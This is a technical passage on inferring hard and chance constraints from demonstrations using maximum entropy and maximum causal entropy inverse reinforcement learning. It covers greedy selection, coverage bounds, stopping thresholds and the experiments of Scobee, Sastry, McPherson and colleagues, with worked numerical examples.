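This amounts to replacing the uniform prior with one that favours short explanations. In the valley, let λ = 0.5. After one trip across the field, closing the bridge gains 1.03, which is more than the penalty. Also closing the tunnel would gain only another 0.28, so the observer closes only the bridge. After ten such trips the gains are ten times as large, and in the best explanation all three routes are closed. This is not necessarily overfitting, because with only the bridge closed and β = 1, we would expect the traveller to take the tunnel on about a quarter of the trips.

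The difficulty is computational, because the 92 minimal constraints in the test grid have about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations, and each extra state, action or feature doubles that number. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anwar, Malik and colleagues avoided listing combinations by training a neural network to give each state-action pair a value near 1 if it is permitted and near 0 if it is forbidden. They penalized values below 1 to encourage the network to forbid as little as possible.

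Anwar and colleagues trained the network on a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its environment, then applied the learned constraint to two other robots. Both of these robots reached expert-level reward. Constraints learned by two comparison methods also prevented violations, but robots using them earned less reward than robots with no constraint. They concluded that the comparison methods had forbidden too much. The result shows that a low violation rate does not establish that a constraint is correct. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect, because the methods also differed in other ways.

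### Minimal constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry use the minimal constraints as the hypothesis space and add them one at a time. In the test grid, each round compares at most 92 candidates and selects the one that eliminates the most remaining probability mass. This greedy algorithm needs a stopping rule because, if it followed the likelihood alone, it would close the bridge, then the tunnel and then the hill, reaching the trivial solution in three steps. A stopping threshold, the smallest improvement in fit that justifies another constraint, replaces the size penalty.

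### The assumptions behind the derivation

The result that the observer should maximise eliminated mass depends on five assumptions.

- The observer knows the reward, including its scale. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that learning the reward and the constraints together is ill-posed without further assumptions. An error in the scale can create false positives. If the traveller's true β is 5 and only the bridge is closed, ten field trips in a row have a probability of 0.935 and need no further explanation. An observer who assumes β = 1 calculates 0.017 instead and may wrongly conclude that the tunnel is closed too.

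- The observer knows the dynamics. Without them, the observer cannot tell which trajectories were possible or calculate Z. Anwar and colleagues relaxed this assumption by sampling trajectories from a simulator, so their algorithm needs access to the simulator but not to its transition probabilities.

- Each action has one certain outcome, so that the expert can in effect choose a whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation that multiplies exp(R(ξ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory, for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, turned to maximum causal entropy instead. Of the 18 methods in the summary table by Liu and colleagues, 13 handle random outcomes.

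- The demonstrations are independent. A traveller who picks the field once and then follows habit provides roughly one observation, not ten. Treating the trips as independent leaves the ranking of constraints unchanged but greatly exaggerates the evidence for the best one.

- No demonstration violates the constraint. A single emergency trip over the closed bridge gives the true explanation a likelihood of zero, however many other trips obey it. Scobee compares this to requiring labelled data, since someone must already have discarded every run that broke the rules.

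## Greedy selection of constraints and its first tests (2019–2020)

To find the best minimal constraint, the observer needs the eliminated mass of every state, action and feature. Adding up trajectories one by one works for four routes across a valley, but is impractical on a grid with eight moves per square, where 12 steps allow up to 8¹² (about 69 billion) sequences of moves. Scobee and Sastry instead calculate all the masses together in two sweeps through time, one backwards and one forwards. Their greedy algorithm repeats these sweeps for every constraint it considers adding.

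### Counting each trajectory once

The backward sweep comes from Ziebart and colleagues and works out how a noisy expert would act at each moment. Let W(s, t) be the sum of exp(reward still to come) over every way of continuing from state s at time t. At the end of a run, W equals 1. Before that, if there is no discounting,

W(s, t) = Σ exp(R(s, a)) W(s′, t + 1),

where the sum runs over the available actions and s′ is the state to which action a leads. The expert's policy is then

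π(a | s, t) = exp(R(s, a)) W(s′, t + 1) / W(s, t).

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values of W and leaves exp(R(ξ)) / W(s₀, 0). Since W(s₀, 0) is the partition function for trajectories that start in s₀, this is exactly the maximum entropy distribution.

To calculate eliminated mass, the algorithm must count each trajectory that violates the constraint once, however many times it does so. The forward sweep of Ziebart and colleagues instead calculates expected feature counts, the average number of times each feature occurs per trajectory. These counts are right for learning a reward because, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and the expected counts under the current reward. But they don't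 work for a hard constraint because they include repeated violations, when the first violation already makes a trajectory impossible.

For example, a journey might have two stages, each with an independent 60% chance of taking a toll road. The expected number of tolls is 1.2, which cannot be a probability. The probability of at least one toll is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If 90% of journeys stop exactly once at a certain inn and the rest do not stop there, the expected number of stops is 0.9. A ranking by expected counts would therefore put a toll ban first, although closing the inn would eliminate more of the probability (0.9 compared with 0.84).

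Scobee and Sastry's forward sweep avoids this error by tracking two probabilities for each state and time step. D(s, t) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. F(s, t) is the probability that the agent is there and has already triggered a particular indicator, such as the one for paying a toll. At the start, D is the distribution over starting states and F is zero everywhere. The sweep then does three calculations at each time step.

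- For each state and action, it finds the probability that could trigger the indicator for the first time: N(s, a, t) = I(s, a) × [D(s, t) − F(s, t)], where I(s, a) is 1 if the pair triggers the indicator and 0 otherwise.
- It moves the agent forward: D(s′, t + 1) = Σ D(s, t) π(a | s, t) P(s′ | s, a).
- It moves the record of triggered indicators forward: F(s′, t + 1) = Σ [F(s, t) + N(s, a, t)] π(a | s, t) P(s′ | s, a).

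Both sums run over all states s and their actions a. If a pair (s, a) triggers the indicator, F + N equals D, so everyone who takes that action now counts as having triggered it. Otherwise, F passes on unchanged. Multiplying by π is valid because the policy depends only on the state and the time, so travellers who have paid a toll behave the same from then on as those who haven't.

In the two-stage journey, F rises to 0.6 after the first stage. The probability that the indicator has not yet been triggered is 0.4, and in 60% of those cases it is triggered at the second stage. This adds 0.24 and gives the correct total of 0.84.

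The eliminated mass is the sum of F over all states at the horizon. A single sweep computes it for every indicator. On Scobee and Sastry's test grid, with up to 648 state-action pairs and 92 indicators, the sweep takes about 60,000 small updates per time step. It also records how each indicator's eliminated mass grows over time. Scobee and Sastry suggest that this history could help with rules that depend on the past, but they do not develop the idea.

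### The greedy loop

The algorithm takes the nominal MDP, a list of candidate constraints, the demonstrations and a stopping threshold d. It builds up a set of inferred constraints, Ĉ, as follows.

1. Start with Ĉ empty.
2. Remove from the nominal MDP every action that Ĉ forbids, and run both sweeps on the result. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates. Of the rest, select the one with the largest eliminated mass.
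3. Calculate how much the selected candidate would improve the fit between the model and the demonstrations.
4. If the improvement is d or less, stop and return Ĉ without the candidate.
5. Otherwise, add the candidate to Ĉ and return to step 2.

The loop runs at most once for each candidate on the list.

The demonstrations influence which candidate comes first only through the check in step 2, which is essential. On the test grid, distance travelled is one of the features, and every move adds to it. Banning that feature would forbid every trajectory, so the ban has a mass of 1 and would be chosen in the first round if the demonstrations did not rule it out.

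The algorithm has to repeat the sweeps in every round because constraints overlap. In the valley, a ban on tolls closes both the bridge and the tunnel. Once the algorithm has added this ban, no remaining trajectory uses either route, so a separate constraint closing the bridge would eliminate nothing. For each new constraint, the algorithm therefore counts only the behaviour it eliminates that earlier constraints still allow.

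The same feature of the loop hides the ambiguity between the bridge and the one-way causeway leading to it, which have exactly the same eliminated mass. The published algorithm has no rule for ties, so its choice may depend on the order in which a program lists the candidates. The other candidate then has an eliminated mass of zero, and the algorithm never adds it to the set. If the algorithm selects the bridge, an observer who sees only the final list might conclude that the bridge is closed and the causeway is open.

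### Maximum coverage and what it guarantees

Choosing constraints one at a time does not always produce the best combination. To find out how much worse the result can be, Scobee and Sastry compare the task with maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection of overlapping sets so that together they cover the most elements. In constraint inference, the elements are trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the nominal model. Each candidate constraint that contradicts no demonstration is a set containing the trajectories it would forbid. A trajectory violates a combination of constraints if it violates at least one of them, so the combination's eliminated mass is the total weight of the trajectories its sets cover.

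The greedy algorithm measures mass under the current model, whose probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 after each new constraint. The rescaling multiplies every candidate's uncovered mass by the same factor, so it does not change which candidate ranks first.

Maximum coverage is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. However, *Better Streaming Algorithms for the Maximum Coverage Problem* (McGregor and Vu, 2016) notes that polynomial-time methods can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, of the best solution. *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage* (Hochbaum and Pathria, 1998) showed that greedy selection achieves this factor for weighted elements, and Scobee and Sastry apply this result to constraints.

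The bound follows from a short argument. Let m* be the mass that the best i constraints eliminate together, and let mⱼ be the mass that the greedy algorithm has eliminated after j rounds. The best i constraints must cover at least m* − mⱼ of what is left, so at least one of them covers (m* − mⱼ)/i or more. The greedy choice covers at least as much as that one. Each round therefore closes at least a fraction 1/i of the remaining gap, and after i rounds

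mᵢ ≥ [1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ] m*.

The factor is 1 for one constraint, because the greedy choice is then the best choice. It falls to 0.75 for two constraints, 0.704 for three and 0.665 for six, and approaches 0.632 as the number of constraints grows.

Hochbaum and Pathria also covered the case where each choice is only approximately the best. If every selected set adds at least a fraction b of the largest possible gain, the overall factor is at least 1 − e⁻ᵇ. This would apply to an observer who estimated the masses roughly. If each choice achieved, say, 90% of the best available mass, the factor would be at least 0.593.

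The guarantee applies to the eliminated probability mass, and constraints that eliminate a good share of the achievable mass can still give a much lower likelihood than the best set. If the best set eliminates 0.99 of the probability, the probability of each demonstration rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The limiting guarantee for the greedy algorithm is 0.632 × 0.99 = 0.626, which raises it by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.626), or about 2.7. With ten demonstrations, the two factors become 10²⁰ and about 19,000. The last few percent of the mass affect the likelihood most, and the bound allows the greedy algorithm to miss them.

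A small example, based on one in Maheshwari's *Max k-coverage*, shows how this can happen. There are 100 equally likely journeys that the expert never makes, with a combined probability of 0.99. Half use the east road and half use the west road, and 26 of the journeys on each road pass through toll gates. A toll ban forbids 52 journeys, while closing either road forbids 50, so the greedy algorithm adds the toll ban first. Closing either road then forbids only 24 more. Together, the two constraints eliminate 0.752 of the probability and make each demonstration about 4 times as likely, whereas closing both roads would have made it 100 times as likely.

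In a third round, the algorithm would close the other road and reach the same likelihood as the best pair. But it never removes a constraint, so the toll ban would stay in the set even though the two closures make it redundant. If the real restrictions are the two closures, the toll ban is a false positive, and an observer who trusted it would needlessly avoid toll gates elsewhere.

The bound also compares the greedy solution with the set that eliminates the most probability mass, which need not be the set of true constraints. Even an exact solver for maximum coverage would have the same bias toward strict explanations. The stopping threshold is the safeguard against this bias.

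### When the algorithm stops

An obvious rule would be to stop when the probability of the demonstrations no longer rises enough. Scobee and Sastry rejected it because the probability of a whole data set depends on its size. Ten copies of the same trip are far less probable than one, even if the model fits each trip equally well. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If P_D(ξ) is the fraction of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ and P_C(ξ) is its probability under constraint C, the divergence is

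D_KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) ln[P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)].

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm adds a constraint only if doing so reduces the divergence by more than the threshold d.

For this model, the fall has a very simple form. Splitting the logarithm gives one part that depends only on the demonstrations and another that equals minus their average log probability. Under the maximum entropy model, the second part is ln Z(C) minus the average reward of the demonstrations. As before, a new constraint that eliminates a share m of the current probability multiplies Z by 1 − m and changes nothing else, so the divergence falls by

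gain = −ln(1 − m).

So the algorithm doesn't need to calculate the divergence. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, it stops when no remaining candidate would eliminate more than 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 9.5%, of the current probability.

The formula does not include the number of demonstrations. In the four-route example with β = 1, an expert who always crosses the field produces the following gains.

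| Round | Closed route | Share of current probability eliminated | Gain | Increase in likelihood, 1 trip | Increase in likelihood, 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge | 0.644 | 1.03 | 2.8 times | 30,500 times |
| 2 | Tunnel | 0.245 | 0.28 | 1.3 times | 17 times |
| 3 | Hill | 0.119 | 0.13 | 1.1 times | 3.6 times |

With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm closes all three routes and reaches the trivial solution even after a single trip, when closing the hill makes the evidence only 1.1 times as likely. A threshold of 0.2 would leave the hill open, and a threshold of 0.5 would close only the bridge. At each threshold, the algorithm would close the same routes after one trip as after a thousand.

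The size penalty from the previous section compares a fixed penalty λ with N times the gain, where N is the number of demonstrations. This is equivalent to a threshold of λ/N on the gain, so the rule can accept constraints with smaller masses as N grows. The threshold in Scobee and Sastry's rule does not shrink with N. For example, a constraint that would eliminate 5% of the current probability has a gain of 0.051. If a thousand demonstrations all avoid it, the likelihood ratio in its favour is above 10²², but a threshold of 0.1 still excludes it.

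More demonstrations can nevertheless reduce false positives, because they visit more of the permitted states and so rule out more candidates. Suppose the algorithm has already found every true constraint and the model is otherwise correct. A permitted state that a share m of trajectories would visit then remains a candidate only if all N demonstrations happen to miss it, which has probability (1 − m)ᴺ, or e to the power of −N times the gain. For a state whose gain is exactly at the threshold of 0.1, this probability is 37% with 10 demonstrations and about 0.005% with 100. With a threshold of 0.01, it would take 1,000 demonstrations to reach the same 0.005%. A fixed threshold is therefore too lenient when there are few demonstrations and needlessly strict when there are many.

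The threshold's effect also depends on how rational the expert is assumed to be. With β = 5, closing the bridge has a gain of about 5, but closing the tunnel next has a gain of only 0.007, since an expert this rational would hardly ever use the tunnel when the field is open. A threshold of 0.1 would then close only the bridge. An observer who doesn't know the scale of the reward can't be very confident that a threshold that works for one task will work for another.

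The gains also do not always make it clear when to stop adding constraints. In a 2021 test with 100 demonstrations on a grid with random outcomes, McPherson and colleagues saw the gains drop off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was also a true constraint, but the sixth was false. It lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while true constraints beyond that area remained undetected.

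### A test on a simulated grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach the bottom-right corner, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions. The reward was minus the distance travelled. Some squares produced a "green" or "blue" feature when the agent moved from them. The true MDP contained state, action and feature constraints, which the nominal MDP lacked. The researchers drew 100 demonstrations from the maximum entropy distribution of the true MDP and ran the algorithm with a threshold of 0.1.

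The algorithm first selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, and had added state constraints by the sixth selection. The selections matched true constraints. The order makes sense because a feature constraint covers several squares and an action constraint applies everywhere on the grid, so each can eliminate many more trajectories than closing one square. The test also showed that the indicators put different kinds of constraints on a common scale, since the algorithm had to compare a colour with a direction of movement and a position.

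But the algorithm missed at least one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal is on the same row as the start and to its right, so even a noisy expert with every move available would rarely go that way. The move's absence from the demonstrations was therefore unsurprising, and banning it eliminated too little probability to pass the threshold. More demonstrations of the same task would not have helped, because the gain does not depend on their number.

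Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent draws for each setting. They measured the false positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that were not in the true MDP. This rate fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds, because the algorithm continued to add constraints that improved the fit only slightly. A threshold of 0.1 gave few false positives with enough demonstrations, and it also kept the divergence fairly low.

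A close fit is poor evidence that the inferred constraints are correct. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence was very low but the false positive rate was high. A few demonstrations leave most of the grid unvisited, so the algorithm can forbid much of it and concentrate probability on the recorded paths.

The false positive rate does not measure missed constraints, so an algorithm that selected one obvious constraint and stopped would score perfectly. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), which uses the same grid, defends the measure by arguing that demonstrations may contain no information about places far from any sensible path. For instance, a group of blocked squares in the upper-left corner might never affect a journey along the bottom of the grid. Counting them as errors would penalise an algorithm for missing constraints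 that the data could not reveal.

That is a fair way to judge the algorithm, but it is not enough for someone who wants to use the constraints it infers. A robot that later starts near the upper-left corner needs to know about the blocked squares, and it may also need to move up and to the left. For safety, missing a prohibition can be much worse than taking a needless detour. The greedy algorithm returns a list of constraints without the posterior probability that each one exists, so its user cannot distinguish a square that is probably safe from one the data provide no information about. Missed constraints can in principle be measured. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* counted them for a different method on random grids and found that they became less common with more demonstrations.

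That method learns a penalty for each state, action and colour, and its authors compared it with the greedy algorithm on Scobee and Sastry's grid. It adjusts the penalties until the expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations, so here the ordinary counts are the right ones. To compare penalties with hard constraints, the researchers converted each penalty into a degree of belief that a constraint exists:

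belief = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)),

where σ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a belief of 0.5. They treated any belief of at least 0.6 as a hard constraint, which requires a penalty of about 1.4σ.

Over 10 sets of up to 100 demonstrations, this method did better than the best version of the greedy algorithm when demonstrations were few and about equally well when they were plentiful. Cut-offs above 0.7 reduced false positives further but worsened the fit, because the method then accepted too few constraints. That this method made fewer mistakes with small samples suggests that lack of data was not the only reason for the greedy algorithm's mistakes. However, the researchers compared several cut-offs on this one grid, so the advantage may not carry over to other grids.

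The simulated test shows that the algorithm can recover several kinds of constraint when its assumptions hold. Scobee and Sastry generated the demonstrations from the same noisy-expert model that the algorithm uses, with the correct reward and no constraint violations. The 10 draws measure how much the results vary between samples from one grid, but not how much they would vary with a different grid, a different expert or an incorrect reward. Scobee and Sastry also chose the threshold of 0.1 by looking at results on this grid, so its good performance there is partly due to tuning.

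### Volunteers walking around an obstacle

The second test used people, whose behaviour might not follow the maximum entropy model. Sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal, going around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into 1-foot-square cells and converted each path into a sequence of cells.

Following the baseline approach described earlier, the researchers used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn the nominal reward from recordings of people doing the same task without the obstacle. They considered only state constraints as candidates, because they had no other features of the environment and assumed that the volunteers could move freely. They kept the threshold of 0.1 from the simulated grid.

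The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it did not select every cell the obstacle covered. Blocking the most attractive routes through the obstacle made visits to its other cells unlikely, so those cells had little eliminated mass left. The omission hardly affects predictions of how people will walk between the same two points, but it could cause a robot approaching from another direction to collide with the obstacle.

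The algorithm also selected three cells that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle but might have added more spurious cells. A higher threshold might have removed some of the spurious cells, along with some real ones.

In his dissertation, Scobee examined the three cells more closely. He found that the inferred constraints predicted the volunteers' walking patterns better than the true obstacle did. The spurious cells shifted more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle, where more of the volunteers had walked. Scobee concluded that the algorithm was working as intended and that something missing from the model had probably influenced the volunteers.

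A habit of passing obstacles on the left, for example, could lead the algorithm to infer a false constraint. The habit might not show up in recordings of an empty room, so the learned reward would not include it. The algorithm can account for a difference between expected and observed behaviour only by forbidding something, so it would represent a preference for the left as a ban on the right. These false positives are harder to remove than those caused by too few demonstrations, because if people consistently avoid a cell that the reward makes attractive, more recordings of the same behaviour will not rule out a constraint on that cell.

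The experiment shows that the method can detect a physical obstacle from human movement with a reward learned from other recordings. The case was favourable because the obstacle stood in the middle of the floor and blocked many of the paths people would otherwise have taken. The test used one obstacle, one starting point and one goal, so it cannot show how often the method would find smaller obstacles or infer obstacles that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry also did not use the inferred constraints to control a robot, so neither of their experiments measured whether the constraints would keep a robot safe.

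## Environments with random outcomes (2021)

Scobee and Sastry's formula for eliminated mass was derived for tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are partly random, as in driving on ice, the formula can make an unconstrained expert look constrained. In 2021, McPherson and colleagues replaced it with a model in which the expert chooses actions but not outcomes. They also introduced constraints that limit the risk of entering a dangerous state instead of forbidding the state.

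### Why the trajectory formula overrates gambles

As noted earlier, Ziebart and colleagues extended the trajectory formula to random outcomes by multiplying each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Suppose an expert can choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that earns +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0, so an expert who judges actions by expected reward has no reason to prefer either. The formula nevertheless gives choosing the gamble a probability of 0.79. The last column of the table shows what happens if the expert picks each action half the time.

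| Outcome | Weight | Probability under the formula | Probability with an even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Gamble, won | ½e² = 3.695 | 0.776 | 0.25 |
| Gamble, lost | ½e⁻² = 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.25 |

According to the formula, experts who gamble win 98% of the time, although the true chance is 50%. The formula also gives an overall win probability of 0.776, although even an expert who always gambled would win only half the time.

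Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the error. The formula implicitly assumes that the agent can influence the outcomes of its actions, with a penalty that grows as the outcome probabilities depart from the true ones. The gamble's value under the formula is ln(½e² + ½e⁻²) = 1.33 rather than 0, because the exponential weights the good outcome far more heavily than the bad one.

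*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A long path always reaches a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise ends in a failure worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, yet without discounting the formula gives it a probability of one third. With enough discounting, the formula gives the shortcut a higher probability than the long path, because the long path reaches the goal later.

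In constraint inference, an expert who plays safe may wrongly appear to be avoiding something attractive. In the first example, a ban on the gamble makes each safe choice 4.76 times as likely under the trajectory formula, but only twice as likely if the expert would otherwise choose evenly between the two options. After ten safe choices, the evidence for the ban is about 6 million to 1 under the formula, when it should be 1,024 to 1.

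The size of the error depends on how much the outcomes differ. If the gamble's reward were only +0.1 or −0.1, the formula would give it a probability of 0.501, which is almost right. A higher rationality parameter β increases the error because it multiplies every reward. With the original gamble and β = 5, the formula gives a single safe choice a probability of about 1 in 11,000.

### When only successful runs become demonstrations

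Scobee and Sastry partly addressed random outcomes in an appendix. With random outcomes, an agent might by bad luck enter an empty state, where a constraint leaves no permitted action. To handle this, they assumed that someone had kept only the runs that avoided empty states, so the demonstrations are a filtered sample of the expert's behaviour.

Let p(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s into an empty state. In the filtered record, these transitions never occur, and the others become more frequent to make up for them:

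P_C(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) / (1 − p(s, a)) for every s′ that is not empty.

Risky actions also appear less often than the expert chose them, because some runs containing them are missing. If π is the expert's real policy, the apparent policy π_C(a | s, t) is proportional to π(a | s, t) × (1 − p(s, a)).

For example, suppose an expert makes 100 trips and chooses equally often between a safe road and a road with a 20% chance of ending in an empty state. Ten of the 50 trips on the risky road fail and are left out of the record. The remaining 90 trips all succeed, and 40 of them (44%) use the risky road. Someone relying only on this record would conclude that the risky road was safe and that the expert chose it slightly less often than they really did.

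If an action is certain to end in an empty state, its apparent probability is zero. The correction then gives the same result as removing dead ends in deterministic tasks.

However, the correction accounts for only the next step. If a road is safe at first but has a dangerous stretch later, the record will omit the runs that failed there, so it will understate how often the expert chose that road at the junction. The formula leaves the probabilities at the junction unchanged because neither road leads directly into an empty state. The correction also accounts only for how someone selected the data, not for how an expert would weigh the risk. Scobee and Sastry wrote that a full treatment would need maximum causal entropy.

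### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart proposed maximum causal entropy in 2010. Its central idea, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), is that an action cannot depend on later states. For example, the expert can respond to a coin toss after seeing it but cannot base an action on how the toss will land.

Causal entropy measures only the randomness in the expert's choices:

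H = E[−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, t)].

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results. In the gamble, if the observer keeps the odds even but assumes that the expert maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the whole trajectory, the coin toss adds ln 2 to the gamble's value. The predicted probability that the expert gambles is then two thirds. With causal entropy, the toss adds nothing and the probability is one half.

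The model needs only one backward sweep, known as the soft Bellman recursion. With no discounting and β folded into the reward, it calculates

Q(s, a, t) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1),

V(s, t) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a, t)),

π(a | s, t) = exp(Q(s, a, t) − V(s, t)).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over permitted actions. Q is the value of taking an action now and then continuing to act as a noisy expert, while V is the value of being in the state before choosing an action. At the horizon, V is zero unless the task has a final reward.

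The recursion can be derived one choice at a time. At a given state, the expert maximises Σ π(a)[Q(a) − ln π(a)], which is the expected value plus the entropy of the choice. This expression equals V minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the distribution exp(Q − V). The divergence is never negative and is zero when π = exp(Q − V), so the expert chooses this policy and the maximum is V. V then serves as the future value for the previous time step, where the same argument applies.

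In a deterministic task, this calculation is the same as the backward sweep in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, with V equal to ln W. It therefore keeps the advantage of comparing whole trajectories. The two models differ when an action has several possible outcomes. Maximum causal entropy averages V over them, while the trajectory formula averages exp(V) and then takes the logarithm, which never gives a lower value. For the gamble, maximum causal entropy gives 0 and the trajectory formula gives 1.33.

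### Chance constraints

In a random environment, a complete ban on a dangerous state may be impossible to obey. A walker on a narrow path always has some chance of slipping off. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which limit the probability that a single action leads into a dangerous state x:

P(x | s, a) ≤ ψ(x).

A limit of ψ(x) = 0 allows no risk, and ψ(x) = 1 imposes no constraint. The expert may take only actions that respect the limit for every dangerous state. Actions need no chance constraints of their own because the expert fully controls which action to take.

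Once ψ is fixed, a chance constraint is still a hard constraint as defined earlier. It forbids every state-action pair whose probability of leading to x exceeds ψ(x). But an expert can obey the constraint and still end up in x by chance, so a demonstration that enters x does not rule out the constraint as long as the action that led there was within the limit.

The limit applies to each step and each dangerous state separately. An expert who accepts a 10% risk on each of ten successive steps has a 65% chance of entering the dangerous state at least once. An action with a 10% chance of leading into each of three dangerous squares also satisfies a limit of 0.1 for every square, although its total risk is 30%. A user who cares about the safety of a whole run would need to check the combined risk.

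### The value ratio

Let C₀ be the constraints that the observer has accepted so far and C₊ the same set with one candidate added. McPherson and colleagues compare the two through the ratio

F(s, t) = exp(V₊(s, t)) / exp(V₀(s, t)),

where the subscripts show which constraints apply. This F has nothing to do with the F in Scobee and Sastry's forward sweep. Banning actions can only lower V, so F lies between 0 and 1.

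In a deterministic task with a single starting state, exp(V) at the start is the partition function, and F is 1 − m, where m is the probability mass the candidate constraint eliminates. The candidate with the lowest F therefore eliminates the most probability. McPherson and colleagues extend this rule to random environments. If every recorded action obeys the candidate, they write an action sequence's probability with the candidate added as P₊ = P₀ / F(s₀, 0), where P₀ is the sequence's probability without it.

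Calculating V₊ from scratch for every candidate would require a separate sweep each time. Their main theorem avoids this by calculating F alongside V₀:

F(s, t) = Σ π₀(a | s, t) Φ(s, a) exp(Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln F(s′, t + 1)).

Here Φ(s, a) is 1 if C₊ permits the action and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 everywhere at the horizon. The proof has three steps.

1. By the soft Bellman recursion, exp(V₊(s, t)) is the sum, over the actions that C₊ permits, of exp(R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₊(s′, t + 1)).
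2. By the definition of F, V₊ = V₀ + ln F. Substituting this for V₊ at the next time step splits each term into exp(Q₀(s, a, t)) × exp(Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln F(s′, t + 1)).
3. Dividing by exp(V₀(s, t)) turns exp(Q₀) into exp(Q₀ − V₀), which is the policy π₀. The result is the formula in the theorem.

If outcomes are certain, the formula reduces to F(s, t) = Σ π₀ Φ F(s′, t + 1). F is then the probability that an expert unaware of the new constraint would happen to obey it from that point on. If outcomes are random, F can be lower than this probability, because the formula takes a geometric average over next states. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state where F is 1 and another where F is 0.25, the geometric average is 0.5, while the ordinary average is 0.625.

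### The cost and accuracy of the single sweep

The algorithm updates V₀ and the values of F for all candidate states and actions in one backward sweep, without Scobee and Sastry's forward sweep. The greedy loop then adds the candidate with the lowest F at the start, makes the enlarged set the new baseline and runs the sweep again.

McPherson and colleagues give the running time as O(|S|²(|S| + |A|)), the same as they quote for the deterministic algorithm, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their pseudocode also loops over time steps and actions, so with T time steps a full sweep takes on the order of T|S|²|A|(|S| + |A|) operations. The actual number is much lower on a grid, because most transitions have zero probability. With 81 squares and eight moves, each of which can end in eight squares, updating F for all 89 candidates takes about 460,000 calculations per time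 step.

The rule that the lowest F gives the highest likelihood is exact in deterministic tasks but holds only on average when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer point this out for the parallel problem of learning a reward, where the likelihood reduces to the reward minus the value of the starting state only if the recorded transitions occur with their true frequencies. A small data set may not match these frequencies closely.

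For example, suppose every trip begins with a ferry that lands in the east or the west with equal probability. Candidate A would forbid 90% of what travellers do in the east, and candidate B would forbid 80% of what they do in the west. At the start, F is √0.1 = 0.316 for A and √0.2 = 0.447 for B, so the algorithm prefers A. But if the only recorded trip landed in the west, B is the correct choice, because it makes that trip five times as likely while A leaves its probability unchanged. With many trips, about half will land on each side and the algorithm's ranking will be right.

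The observer could avoid this problem with values that the sweep has already calculated. For each recorded step that obeys the candidate, the probability of the action changes by a factor of

exp(Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln F(s′, t + 1)) / F(s, t).

Multiplying these factors gives the exact likelihood ratio for the recorded trips.

McPherson and colleagues also rely on Scobee and Sastry's guarantee for greedy selection, which applies to covering a set of trajectories and does not carry over to 1 − F. The same ferry with three candidate constraints gives a counterexample. Two candidates each forbid a separate 49.5% of the behaviour in the east, and the third forbids 50% of the behaviour in the west. The greedy algorithm adds the western candidate first, because it gives 1 − F = 0.293 and either eastern one gives 0.289. Adding an eastern candidate next brings 1 − F to 0.498, whereas the two eastern candidates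 together would have reached 0.9. The greedy result is therefore only 55% of the best, below the 75% guaranteed for two constraints in a deterministic task.

### A short path and a long one

Suppose a walker can take a short path along a riverbank, with a reward of −1 and a 20% chance of slipping into the water, or a long path with a reward of −3 and no such risk. Slipping does not change the reward, and β = 1. Without constraints, the walker takes the short path with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.881 and the long path with probability 0.119.

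| Risk limit for the water | Short path permitted? | F | Probability of the long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.1 | No | 0.119 | 1 |
| ψ = 0.25 | Yes | 1 | 0.119 |

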